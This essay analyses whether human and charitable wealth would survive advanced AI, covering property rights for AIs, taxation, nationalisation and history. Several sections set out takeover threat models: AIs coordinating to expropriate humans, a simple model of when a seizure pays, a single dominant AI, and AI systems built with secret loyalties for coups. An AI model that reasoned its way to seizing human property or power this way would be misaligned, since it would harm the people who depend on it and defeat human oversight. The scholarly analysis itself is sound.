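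The cost of fighting is another reason for peace. If war destroys 20% of all resources, the winner takes the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning, then each can expect 40% of the original total on average. Both would prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. This is less reassuring for human owners if they are likely to lose. With a 5% chance of winning, humans would get 4% on average from a war and the AIs 76%. Both would then prefer a settlement that left humans with 10%, even if humans had owned half of everything beforehand. The cost of war therefore gives AIs a reason to bargain, but not to respect existing property rights.

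*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, drops the assumption that humans have anything to sell. Assadi works at Mechanize, which supplies training environments to AI developers. His argument is about coordination between AIs. If some of them seized all human property, every other owner would have to ask whether it was next. Owners who expected to lose their earnings would work and invest less, which would leave less for anyone to buy.

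He explained the mechanism in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. If there are several grades of AI and progress eventually makes the weakest obsolete, those AIs will live on their savings, as humans do. It would therefore be dangerous for them to accept a rule that lets useful owners liquidate useless ones. The most capable AIs might feel safe, but they could still face a strike by the lesser AIs they employ. This roughly fills the gap in Patel's comparison, because the AIs who pay for the pensioners expect to become pensioners themselves.

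Assadi's main evidence that expropriation damages an economy is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to expropriation. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories, and a farmer whose crop is taken has less reason to plant the next one. Expropriating human investors who do no work need not directly affect output, so nearly all the damage would have to come from the AIs' fear for their own property.

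Here is how the four arguments differ:

| | Why AIs would respect human property | Must human labour stay worth buying? | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | They use one law for themselves and for humans | No | AIs adopt a separate law, or change the common one |
| Patel | Working within existing institutions is easier than leaving them | Helpful at first, not later | The rules become so onerous that leaving pays |
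| Salib and Goldstein | Continued trade is worth more than a single seizure | Yes | Humans can do nothing that AIs would pay for |
| Assadi | Seizure would make other AIs' property insecure | No | One AI dominates, or AIs can single out humans |

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, so their argument could work even if there were only one. Assadi's argument requires many AIs with something to fear from each other. Human property could therefore survive either the loss of useful human work or the rise of a single dominant AI, but neither argument gives a reason to expect it to survive both.

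Rights for AIs would also change what a fund can own. Under Assadi's proposal, people could still own land, data centres and AI companies, but not the AIs themselves, which could demand wages. A developer would recover its costs only if its AIs chose to share their pay or the law gave it a stake in them. Filan has asked whether such rights would in effect pause AI development. A donor's fund invested in AI companies might become more secure but lose much of its return.

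### What a seizure would gain

A small model shows how much Assadi's argument depends on the amount humans own. The numbers are purely illustrative. Humans hold a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every AI's holdings grow by h/(1 − h). But the seizure also destroys a fraction d of all wealth through disruption, and it adds a probability p that the AI later loses everything to a similar seizure. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth should hold back if:

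(1 − p)(1 − d) < 1 − h

When p and d are small, this is roughly the same as p + d > h.

| Human share of wealth | Gain to each AI before losses | Added risk above which AIs hold back (no disruption) | The same, if disruption destroys 3% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 48.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% | 2.1% |

Assadi's mechanism would protect a small human share of wealth far better than a large one. If humans own half of everything, the AIs can double their wealth by seizing the human share, and only a very high risk of losing that wealth later would deter them. A modest risk is enough if humans own 5%.

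This is a problem for anyone who hopes to shape the future through ownership, because a human share large enough to steer the economy would also be well worth taking. A single donor is in a slightly better position, since h is the share held by all humans together. Even if humans owned only 5% of all wealth, one donor's fund could still be among the larger sources of money in a dispute that few others funded.

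The result also depends on AIs thinking that their own property could be seized next. If they all understand the new rule as "humans may not own property" and are confident that it will go no further, the added risk p is zero. Disruption, d, could also be slight if humans do no work. If d is 0.5%, seizing a 5% share leaves each AI 4.7% richer, and the AIs gain from seizing any human share above 0.5%.

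People could make seizing their property more damaging for AIs by resisting. Assadi told Filan that insurgents often do a lot of damage even when they lose. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. Such threats would deter a seizure without relying on property law, but only as long as AIs could not disarm them.

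### Claims with no power behind them

Many people who study the risks of AI think the debate over inequality wrongly assumes that human property rights will survive advanced AI. *Dos Capital*, a response by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality, quotes several of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about superintelligent AI, asks why such a system would care who owns what under human law. He compares a legal title to a card with "I OWN YOU" written in crayon that someone waves at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says property has not historically been robust to changes this large. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, mocks people who stop believing that their labour will always be valuable and decide instead that their shares in AI companies will be.

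thezvi adds that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that people survive, keep control and remain the main owners of capital. He also summarises an argument of Kulveit's that explains why ownership might fail. Once humans contribute almost nothing to production or to military force, they can no longer threaten anyone, and they will eventually lose control of the state that enforces their claims.

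Assadi answers that owners often keep property they could never defend. Alaska's private and state wealth totals about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave this wealth alone mainly because nobody's property would be safe if they took it.

The example shows that a weak owner can be secure if stronger parties have reasons to respect the claim. It is not evidence that AIs would have such reasons, and Assadi told AXRP that he meant it as a hypothetical. Alaskans also work, vote and resemble the people who would be taking their property. A Texan can easily imagine that Texas would be next, but an AI would have the same worry only if it believed that a rule against humans might one day apply to AIs.

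### Drawing the line around humans

thezvi thinks AIs would draw exactly this line. If humans were not losing their wealth fast enough, he would expect AIs to coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. He says this has been common in history when a group without power held a lot of wealth.

Assadi replies that most possible divisions of the world never lead to war. He expects coalitions to include both humans and AIs, and he expects AIs to side against each other once humans are obsolete. He thinks denying AIs all rights would unite them against humans, and he cites slave revolts, including the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804. This is a reasonable argument for treating AIs well, but it does not show that AIs with rights would include humans in their own system.

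The removal of the Cherokees is a hard case for Assadi, whose account is the source for all the conquests discussed here. He writes that the Cherokees had treaties with the federal government, had taken up modern farming and had set up a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He considers the removal irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed became more costly.

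He may be right that a calculating AI would avoid this mistake, but the Cherokees still lost their land. The costs he describes also came from other tribes, who belonged to the same group as the victims. He does not claim that white farmers stopped investing because they feared for their own land, but his theory needs AIs to react that way. Salib and Goldstein cite a case with a wider effect, in which the Portuguese Inquisition took the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition, because the king and the nobility had little power over the Church.

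Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's policy, but the Cherokees would have lost most of their land under that too. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up intensive farming and then give up the land in a partly forced sale. Assadi told Filan that they might have needed only about 10% of it, and that the plan was economically rational, though he didn't call it just. A human owner given the same terms by AIs might live well on what was left, but a fund that lost 90% of its assets would have a tenth of the influence, if influence is proportional to wealth.

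Filan also raised the possibility of a chain reaction, in which one AI starts expropriating people and the others then have less reason to hold back. If each AI independently had a 0.5% chance of starting, the chance that at least one would do so is 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other. That could work if most of them wanted to preserve the system and were strong enough to stop the offender.

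### One AI, or many acting together

A single AI that surpassed everyone else would have no other owners to reassure, and Assadi agrees that his argument fails in that case, which he considers unlikely. The route usually proposed to such an AI is an intelligence explosion in software alone, without new chips. This depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 for AI in recent years. He lowers his estimate of an explosion to between 5% and 10% because the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all their own data. Both are reasons to lower the estimate, but the size of the reduction is his own judgement.

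He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually instead, because their abilities are uneven. When he wrote, in January 2026, models could solve very hard mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. AIs with such gaps need human partners, and by the time the gaps close, the AIs would have accumulated savings and contracts under human law. But such gaps can close quickly, and the argument only works if AIs have acquired property worth protecting by then.

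Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or something comparable at roughly 5% to 10% even if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of this risk comes from scenarios in which a single AI becomes dominant. He is optimistic about human survival but not about the survival of every fund, because he expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

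A group of AIs could have the same effect as a single AI if they coordinated well enough. Property rights help owners who can't fully trust each other, and AIs with perfect trust would not need them. Assadi answers that even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or can't bind their future selves. Neural networks are hard to inspect, and an AI built to enforce a treaty might contain a hidden flaw. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would coordinate perfectly, but they would need much less coordination to agree on a rule against humans.

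AI systems might also find humans too limited to include, just as people don't make contracts with ants. Assadi borrowed a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if people could explain the job to them, and AIs can talk to people. Filan objected that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway, even though this might set a bad example for future AIs. Assadi said that pigs don't follow any rule against killing in return, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them.

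His other comparison is between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man may never understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, but Amazon does not take his ice cream. However, the man has the protection of courts and police that Amazon does not control. If AIs ran the courts and the police, his safety would depend on the AIs' restraint, which is what is in doubt.

Assadi is right that conquerors have often stopped short of taking everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the Chinese and turn northern China into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the population instead. But these conquerors needed local rulers to govern and local people to work and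 pay taxes. The cases therefore fit Salib and Goldstein's argument, in which humans stay useful, better than Assadi's argument about humans who are no longer useful.

Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. The island had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years, and its small population had lost much of its technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire. British settlers found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and sent most of the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Filan pointed out that the gap between AIs and humans could eventually become just as large. In that case, the safety of human property would depend on whether a shared legal history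 still restrained AIs that no longer needed anything from people.

### Losing ground within the law

AIs might come to own most property without breaking the law. thezvi argues that if AIs can own capital, those that invest for themselves will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all capital, even if everyone respects human property. Assadi largely agrees. He expects AIs to earn higher wages than humans, invest the money and eventually control most property.

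As with the two owners who saved at different rates, humans could grow many times richer while their share of total wealth shrank. In the seizure model, a smaller share makes them safer because there is proportionally less to take. This outcome would suit Hanson's retirees. But if a donor's fund only kept pace with other human investors, its share of the world's wealth would shrink just as fast, even if everyone followed the rules.

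AIs could also use politics, as Hanson's remark about voting suggests. Salib and Goldstein do not think AIs need the vote to secure their contracts and property. Foreign companies and resident non-citizens can enforce contracts without voting, and few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless. Rich AIs could still pay for lobbying and persuasion. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs to invest in political influence or weapons as a condition of keeping their rights. Human governments would have to pass this law and keep enforcing it while AIs supplied a growing share of their tax revenue.

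## Political arguments: would governments leave private wealth in place?

Even if AI systems never took anything from people, savers could lose their money to other people. Voters might tax it away. A government might take over the AI companies a fund had invested in. A small group controlling AI-run armed forces might seize power and take whatever it wanted. These dangers threaten different assets, so a precaution against one can increase a fund's exposure to another.

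### Taxes on owners

Governments hold back from very high taxes partly because they want people to work hard and start businesses. Trammell and Patel argue that this reason disappears once machines do the work. They also think voters see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so a democracy might equalise capital income without weakening personal rights in general. thezvi rejects many of their assumptions but agrees on this point. He expects that if voters stayed in control while inequality became extreme, they would redistribute wealth on a massive scale and perhaps confiscate the largest fortunes.

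The size of the tax needed would depend on its purpose. thezvi notes that in a very rich economy, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. If output per person rose tenfold, a tenth of that output would pay everybody today's average income, and most funds could survive a tax of that size. Trammell and Patel also want to keep power widely spread, so they favour high and progressive taxes on capital itself.

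Such a tax might even help a small fund. Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on a dispute and everyone else involved has $99 million in total. If a progressive tax takes half of the others' money and exempts the donor, the donor's share of the money rises from 1% to about 2%. A flat tax on everyone would leave it at 1%, unless the government spent the revenue on one side of the dispute.

Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would do more economic damage in an automated economy than it does today. Growth now comes mainly from labour-saving technology, but it would then come from accumulating capital, so a tax that discouraged saving would slow growth. A government worried about falling behind its rivals might therefore keep the tax low.

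Recent American votes suggest people are more willing to tax high incomes than large fortunes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that 52% of California voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on people worth more than $1 billion. Californians also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets that only another ballot measure can undo. But they extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado backed taxes on incomes above $1 million.

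Opponents of California's billionaire tax outspent its supporters by ten to one, and one committee raised more than $333 million. That was cheap for the people it protected, since a 5% tax on a single $100 billion fortune is $5 billion. If fortunes grow much larger, their owners could fund similar campaigns with an even smaller share of their wealth. But opponents relied heavily on the warning that billionaires would leave, and leaving California is easier than leaving the United States.

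### How fast capital could leave

Trammell and Patel think full automation would make this warning more serious, because capital could move faster. In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax on capital, the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, this happens by the end of the first year.

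The exact time depends on what the investor does with income from the high-tax country:

| Annual return | Investor moves income from both countries to the low-tax one | Investor reinvests only the income earned in the low-tax country |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 14.2 years |
| 100% | 7 months | 1 year |

If all the income moves, total capital has to grow by half, from two units to three, because one unit stays where it is. If the investor spends the income from the high-tax country, or the government takes it, the capital in the low-tax country has to double from its own income.

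These figures assume that equipment doesn't wear out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. Suppose the investor has $1 million of chips in each country, earns 5% after depreciation and buys new chips only in the low-tax country. After a year, the high-tax country has $700,000 of chips and the low-tax country has $1.4 million, twice as much. Fast depreciation can therefore make capital highly mobile even if returns stay ordinary.

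Automation would also let investors build in places without skilled workers. Eventually they might put capital in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Moving machines abroad does not always free their owner from tax. A country can tax its residents on what they own abroad if it can find out about it. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel think this pressure works because tax havens have small economies, but could fail if a haven attracted enough capital to outgrow the countries trying to punish it. thezvi is more confident that powerful governments could control capital on Earth if they wanted to. Another option, which Growiec and colleagues attribute to Garman, is to base companies' contributions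 on their domestic sales, so that moving a factory would not reduce them.

Mobility protects a charitable fund less than it protects a rich individual. The fund's trustees can buy foreign shares, but they usually can't move the fund itself out of the legal system that created it.

### What the proposals would do to a fund

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they would give citizens over capital. At one end, owners give money away. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the capital that funds it only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, also gives the state a shareholder's rights, which it keeps even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves.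 At the other end, citizens would also get devices to redirect, shut down or destroy some of the equipment they owned. Trammell and Ho compare these "kill switches" to a strike, because citizens could use them to stop production as workers can today.

The classification deliberately leaves out how the state would raise the money, which is what an existing owner most needs to know. In their survey, Growiec and colleagues find that a basic income does little by itself to reduce inequality, so most of the effect comes from the tax that pays for it. A capital tax redistributes the income from assets but leaves the assets with their owners, while universal basic capital redistributes the assets too. They rate a tax on AI software as the least effective option, because they expect the income to go to the owners of chips and robots instead.

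Neither work deals with charitable funds, but the likely effects follow from how each policy works:

| Policy | What would happen to an existing fund, if the policy covered it |
|---|---|
| Capital income tax, paid out as basic income | The fund keeps its assets but grows more slowly. At a 30% return and a 50% tax, it grows 16-fold in 20 years instead of 190-fold. |
| Consumption tax | The fund pays nothing while it waits but can buy less later. A tax that doubles prices halves its purchasing power. |
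| Sovereign wealth fund or universal basic capital, paid for with company shares | The fund owns a smaller part of each company and has fewer of the votes. |
| Permits to build chips and robots | New investments cost more. Chips the fund already owns may gain value, because the cap makes them scarcer. |
| Land tax | Land loses value as soon as buyers expect the tax, so the current owner bears most of the cost. |
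| Tax on AI software | Shares in AI developers suffer at first, but the effect fades if software earns a shrinking share of income. |
| Minimum spending rule | Trustees have to spend the money early, whatever the donor intended. |

The spending rule is the most direct threat to patient philanthropy. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must, so that the fortunes of people who save a lot can't outgrow everyone else's. They note that confiscating whatever an owner should have spent but didn't would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. A government that set the minimum close to the rate of return would stop every fund from growing.

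Foundations would do better under another of their proposals, heavy taxes on large inheritances. A foundation doesn't die, so the tax would apply to it only if lawmakers wrote a special rule. Rich families would then have a strong reason to move their money into foundations, which would give lawmakers a strong reason to write that rule.

### Taking over the AI companies

The American government already owns shares in private firms. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts direct stakes in more than a dozen companies under the Trump administration, which used defence and semiconductor laws and converted government loans into shares. The government may take stakes in AI companies next. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman was proposing a 5% stake in leading AI companies for American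 public funds. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and give the government a financial interest in the company's growth.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 goes much further and would make large AI companies hand over half their equity to a public fund. His Senate office estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and paying out 5% a year would give each American more than $1,000. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, this tax on equity would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data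 centres and advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest of the company.

This would hit charities as hard as other shareholders, because the company pays the tax. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion, would shrink to 13%, worth about $110 billion, if the company's total value stayed the same. Owners of broad index funds would also lose money. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts eight technology companies with large AI activities at more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of big American companies. If the state took half of all eight, a fund that tracked the index would lose about a fifth of its value. The bill would take less, because it spares the parts of these companies unrelated to AI.

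In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won major victories in the November elections, so that may soon change, though getting the president's signature would still be an obstacle. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

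A possible partial takeover is a weak argument against holding AI shares if they make large gains first. Suppose they rise tenfold while a safer asset doubles. An owner who then lost half the shares would still have five times the original investment. On average, the safer asset would do better only if the chance of a total seizure without compensation were above 80%. The timing of a takeover matters more than the size of the government's stake. If a government bought out all shareholders at the market price before the large gains, they would miss the growth that was their reason for holding the shares.

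Governments could also nationalise AI companies after they fail. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors decide they are worth nothing, by which point shareholders would already have lost their money.

A government can get much of what it wants from a company without owning any shares. In February 2026, the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is unclear how the law could have applied. In a comment on *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the American government might control AI labs, one of its writers says that owning frontier AI is different from controlling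 it. A donor who holds shares for their dividends might lose little from this kind of control, but one who holds them to influence the company could lose all of that influence.

### Whether voters would keep their power

Taxation and lawful nationalisation both assume that citizens, or at least the law, still control the government. Trammell and Patel set out an argument against this assumption, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Industrialisation gave economic power to a large number of workers who could easily organise, and democracy spread as a result. If AI takes away that economic power, workers may lose their political power too. Trammell and Ho explain how industrialisation led to democracy: factories needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities, and these workers could strike if the government refused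 to give them a voice.

Trammell and Ho consider this too fatalistic. Like Patel, they point out that rich countries already support pensioners, and they add that the disabled and the destitute receive support too. The arrangement lasts because taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, so each rich person pays as long as the others do. They concede that one might want a firmer guarantee than the continued cooperation of the rich.

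Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to disrupt might provide that guarantee. People who are no longer needed for production may still be able to destroy things, and AI could spread this ability by, for example, making biological weapons easier to build. Without recommending blackmail with such weapons, they argue that a society could deliberately design a system in which ordinary people kept enough power to demand a say, just as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

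Kulveit replies that this power would vanish too, and thezvi agrees. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay makes the same case. A virus kills people, so it would be a poor threat against a state that ran mostly on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to treat every free citizen as a danger and reduce their number. Predictive policing might also detect a revolt before it began.

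The reply is strong against biological weapons but weaker against kill switches, which threaten machines instead of people. However, citizens would need to have kill switches in place before losing their influence, and would then have to stop the state from disabling them. A government that still answered to voters might see no need for such a dangerous system, and one that didn't would have no reason to build it.

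### Coups and dominant countries

Seizing a state has usually required many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Tom Davidson's work on AI-enabled coups examines what happens if AI systems replace these soldiers and officials. A head of state could deploy military systems that obeyed the leader personally, even when the orders were illegal. Insiders at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopted. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, break into computers and outwit opponents.

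Property would lose an important protection after such a coup. Rulers who depend on farmers, engineers and investors have a reason to leave them some wealth, but a group with automated factories and an automated army would not need any of them. Even so, thezvi guesses that most such groups would redistribute some wealth while keeping control. A saver who wanted only a comfortable life could then be fine, but a donor could keep every dollar and still be unable to influence any decision with it.

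Money abroad would be safer, unless the country where the coup happened came to dominate the others. Trammell and Patel cite Davidson for the possibility that one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. This is more plausible when growth is fast. Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output. If its output grows by 3% a year and the rest of the world's by 2%, it will take more than a century to outproduce the rest combined. If the rates are 100% and 30%, it will take about two and a half years.

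In the fast case, the share of world output produced outside the leading country falls from 75% to about 4% after ten years. If wealth follows output, a fund that kept pace with other investors outside that country would lose about 95% of its share of world wealth, even if no one took any of its property. The fund could avoid this by investing in the leading country, but it would then be a foreign owner with no vote, and no other country could pressure the government it depended on.

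### Which holdings are most exposed

The ratings below are judgements drawn from these arguments, for a fund in a country like the United States.

| Holding | Democratic taxation | Nationalisation of AI firms | Seizure by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | High, because the gains are large and conspicuous | Highest | High, because the group needs the companies |
| Broad share index | Moderate | Moderate | High for domestic companies |
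| Chips and data centres | Moderate, because owners can replace them elsewhere | High, if the law covers AI infrastructure | High, because they are useful and hard to hide |
| Land | High, because it can't move | Low | Moderate |
| Shares in foreign companies | Moderate, if the owner stays at home | Low | Lowest, unless the group's country dominates |
| Control rights without a financial stake | Lowest, because there is little to tax | High | Highest, because they work only if courts enforce them |

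A charitable fund faces the same risks as its assets, with some differences due to its legal form. Exemptions may spare it from ordinary taxes, which would raise its share of wealth relative to taxed investors. But it depends on lawmakers to keep the exemption and to let it go on saving. The exemption would not protect it from a levy collected in company shares. After a coup, a foundation that paid for advocates and lawsuits would probably be in more danger than a private investor with the same portfolio, because it could organise opposition.

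A wealth tax would hardly affect Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, unlike a rich foundation, because the trust's power to elect directors carries no economic rights. But the Sanders bill would give the public commission board seats and voting rights, and the trustees might then have to share control of the company or lose it.

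## The historical record of fortunes, stock markets and endowments

Governments have seized land, shut stock exchanges and changed the terms of old bequests many times, so we can partly check these arguments against history. Economists have good records of stock markets and a few careful studies of family fortunes, but the evidence on endowments is mostly single cases. None of this evidence comes from an economy that had stopped needing human labour. The nearest precedents are the Industrial Revolution, which created new kinds of capital, and the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century, which took capital from its owners.

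### When stock markets closed

Estimates of long-run returns on shares usually come from the United States, which has had no invasion or revolution since its stock market became important. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets to see how typical the American record was. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. At those rates, over 75 years $1 grows to about $23 in the United States and $1.80 in the median country.

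Neither figure includes dividends. *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) also reports that an index of all the markets outside the United States, weighted by the size of each economy, rose 3.39% a year. Large economies therefore did much better than the typical country, and an investor who spread money around the world would have come fairly close to the American result. The 0.8% figure is a better guide for someone who could invest only at home and didn't know in advance which country would do well.

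Jorion and Goetzmann had to estimate what shareholders lost when a market closed. If trading later resumed, they spread the fall in prices evenly over the gap. If the market never reopened, they assumed that shares lost 75% of their value in the last month. An earlier version of their study, which the American research organisation NBER summarised in *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), assumed a 50% loss. Its world index returned 4.74% a year on that assumption, but 5.35% if it counted each market only since its last interruption. Over 74 years, the higher return would leave an investor about 50% richer than the lower one.

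Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think these methods are much too generous. They argue that shareholders in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 lost everything, so the remaining value should be zero instead of a quarter. They also object to joining prices from before and after a temporary market closure. Austrian shares traded again after the Second World War, but a Jewish family in Vienna whose shares the Nazis had taken did not benefit.

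Białkowski and Ronn accept that zero is an extreme assumption, since some owners kept their property. The choice of assumption hardly matters to an investor with 5% of a portfolio in the lost market, who loses 3.75% of the portfolio on one assumption and 5% on the other, but it matters a great deal to a fund with all its assets in one country. The average shareholder's loss is the wrong measure for that fund, because the donor needs to know whether it would still have a claim.

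A fund can also keep its assets but be unable to use them in time. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* lists 15 countries whose exchanges closed during the Second World War or soon after. London's was shut for less than a week in September 1939, but Japan's stayed closed from September 1945 to May 1949. Japan's new constitution took effect during that closure, in 1947, so trustees in Tokyo who needed to sell shares to influence it would have had to find buyers privately.

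Prices gave some warning of which markets would fail. According to NBER, markets that closed permanently fell by 27% in the year before closing, while those that eventually recovered fell by 16%. But the gap is too small for trustees to act on confidently, and by the time they saw it they would already have lost about a quarter of the money.

### Thirty years in a developed country

Few donors who expect AGI soon plan to wait 75 years. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, studied periods of up to 30 years, using about 2,700 combined years of returns from 39 developed countries. They chose countries by standards that could have been applied at the time, so countries that later declined stayed in the sample. They also kept the wars, hyperinflations and exchange closures that other researchers had often left out. They simulated many 30-year investments by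 drawing repeatedly from these histories.

Over 30 years, an investor in domestic shares had a 12.1% chance of losing purchasing power. In the worst 5% of cases, $1 shrank to $0.47 or less, while in the best 5% it grew to at least $23.30. The same method applied only to American data gives a 1.2% chance of a loss. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21% after inflation over the next 30 years. Based on American data alone, the chance of a result that bad was 0.5%.

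For a donor who wants influence, these losses matter, but so does any fall in the fund's share of total wealth. If total wealth grows by 3% a year, it more than doubles in 30 years, and a fund that only keeps its purchasing power loses 59% of its share. The chance that a fund's share falls is therefore well above 12%.

Holding shares in other countries helped a lot. In a follow-up, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O’Doherty (2021), in *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills*, compared four kinds of asset in 38 countries between 1890 and 2019:

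| Asset | Average real value of $1 after 30 years | Chance of a real loss | The same, if domestic shares also lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic shares | $7.45 | 12.6% | |
| Foreign shares | $7.83 | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Ten-year government bonds | $2.34 | 26.8% | 61.0% |
| Short-term government bills | $1.32 | 36.9% | 60.4% |

Bonds and bills, which many people regard as safe, were the most likely to lose value, mainly because of inflation. They also tended to lose value when domestic shares did. Foreign shares were the best protection, although their chance of a loss tripled when domestic shares lost money. Domestic shares were more likely to lose money when investors bought them at high prices (a 16.2% chance) than at low ones (7.3%).

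The foreign-share figures apply only if investors could collect what they owned abroad, and in wartime they often couldn't. Białkowski and Ronn point out that British and American owners of shares in enemy countries lost them when their own governments entered the war.

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton) reports that $1 invested in American shares at the start of 1900 had grown to $3,296 by the end of 2025 after inflation, or 6.6% a year, with dividends reinvested. Shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous records, but this sample excludes the worst cases, because a country has a continuous record only if its markets survived. CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?* reports that critics raised this problem with an earlier edition of the data, which had left out Russia and Austria, and that the researchers later added more markets.

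### Families that lost everything in China

China's Communist government set out to eliminate the advantages of the old elite. In the 1950s it took land from rich families and gave it to poor ones. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, it closed secondary schools and universities for years, and when they reopened it kept out the children of the old elite.

*Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) followed three generations of rural families through this period. It took land ownership from county archives and linked people in a modern household survey to the class label officials gave their grandparents. Landlords and rich peasants, about a tenth of the population, made up the old elite. They had owned six times as much land as other households, but after the reform they owned no more than poor peasants. Their children had less schooling than other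 children and were more likely to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

By 2010 the grandchildren were ahead again, earning 16% more than people from other families and having over 11% more years of schooling. They had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth of earners, compared with 10% if family background made no difference. The comparable figure is 14.1% in the United States, which had not tried such drastic measures.

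Alesina and colleagues found that elite families recovered by passing on skills and attitudes at home. Descendants of the elite did better in reading tests than others with the same schooling, were more likely to believe that effort is rewarded, and worked longer hours. These differences were stronger among people who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents had died early. Relatives also mattered, as the recovery was larger in counties with strong clans, whose central figures had often been the old landowners. Hidden wealth doesn't seem to explain the recovery, because officials had confiscated property thoroughly and farms became collective from 1954.

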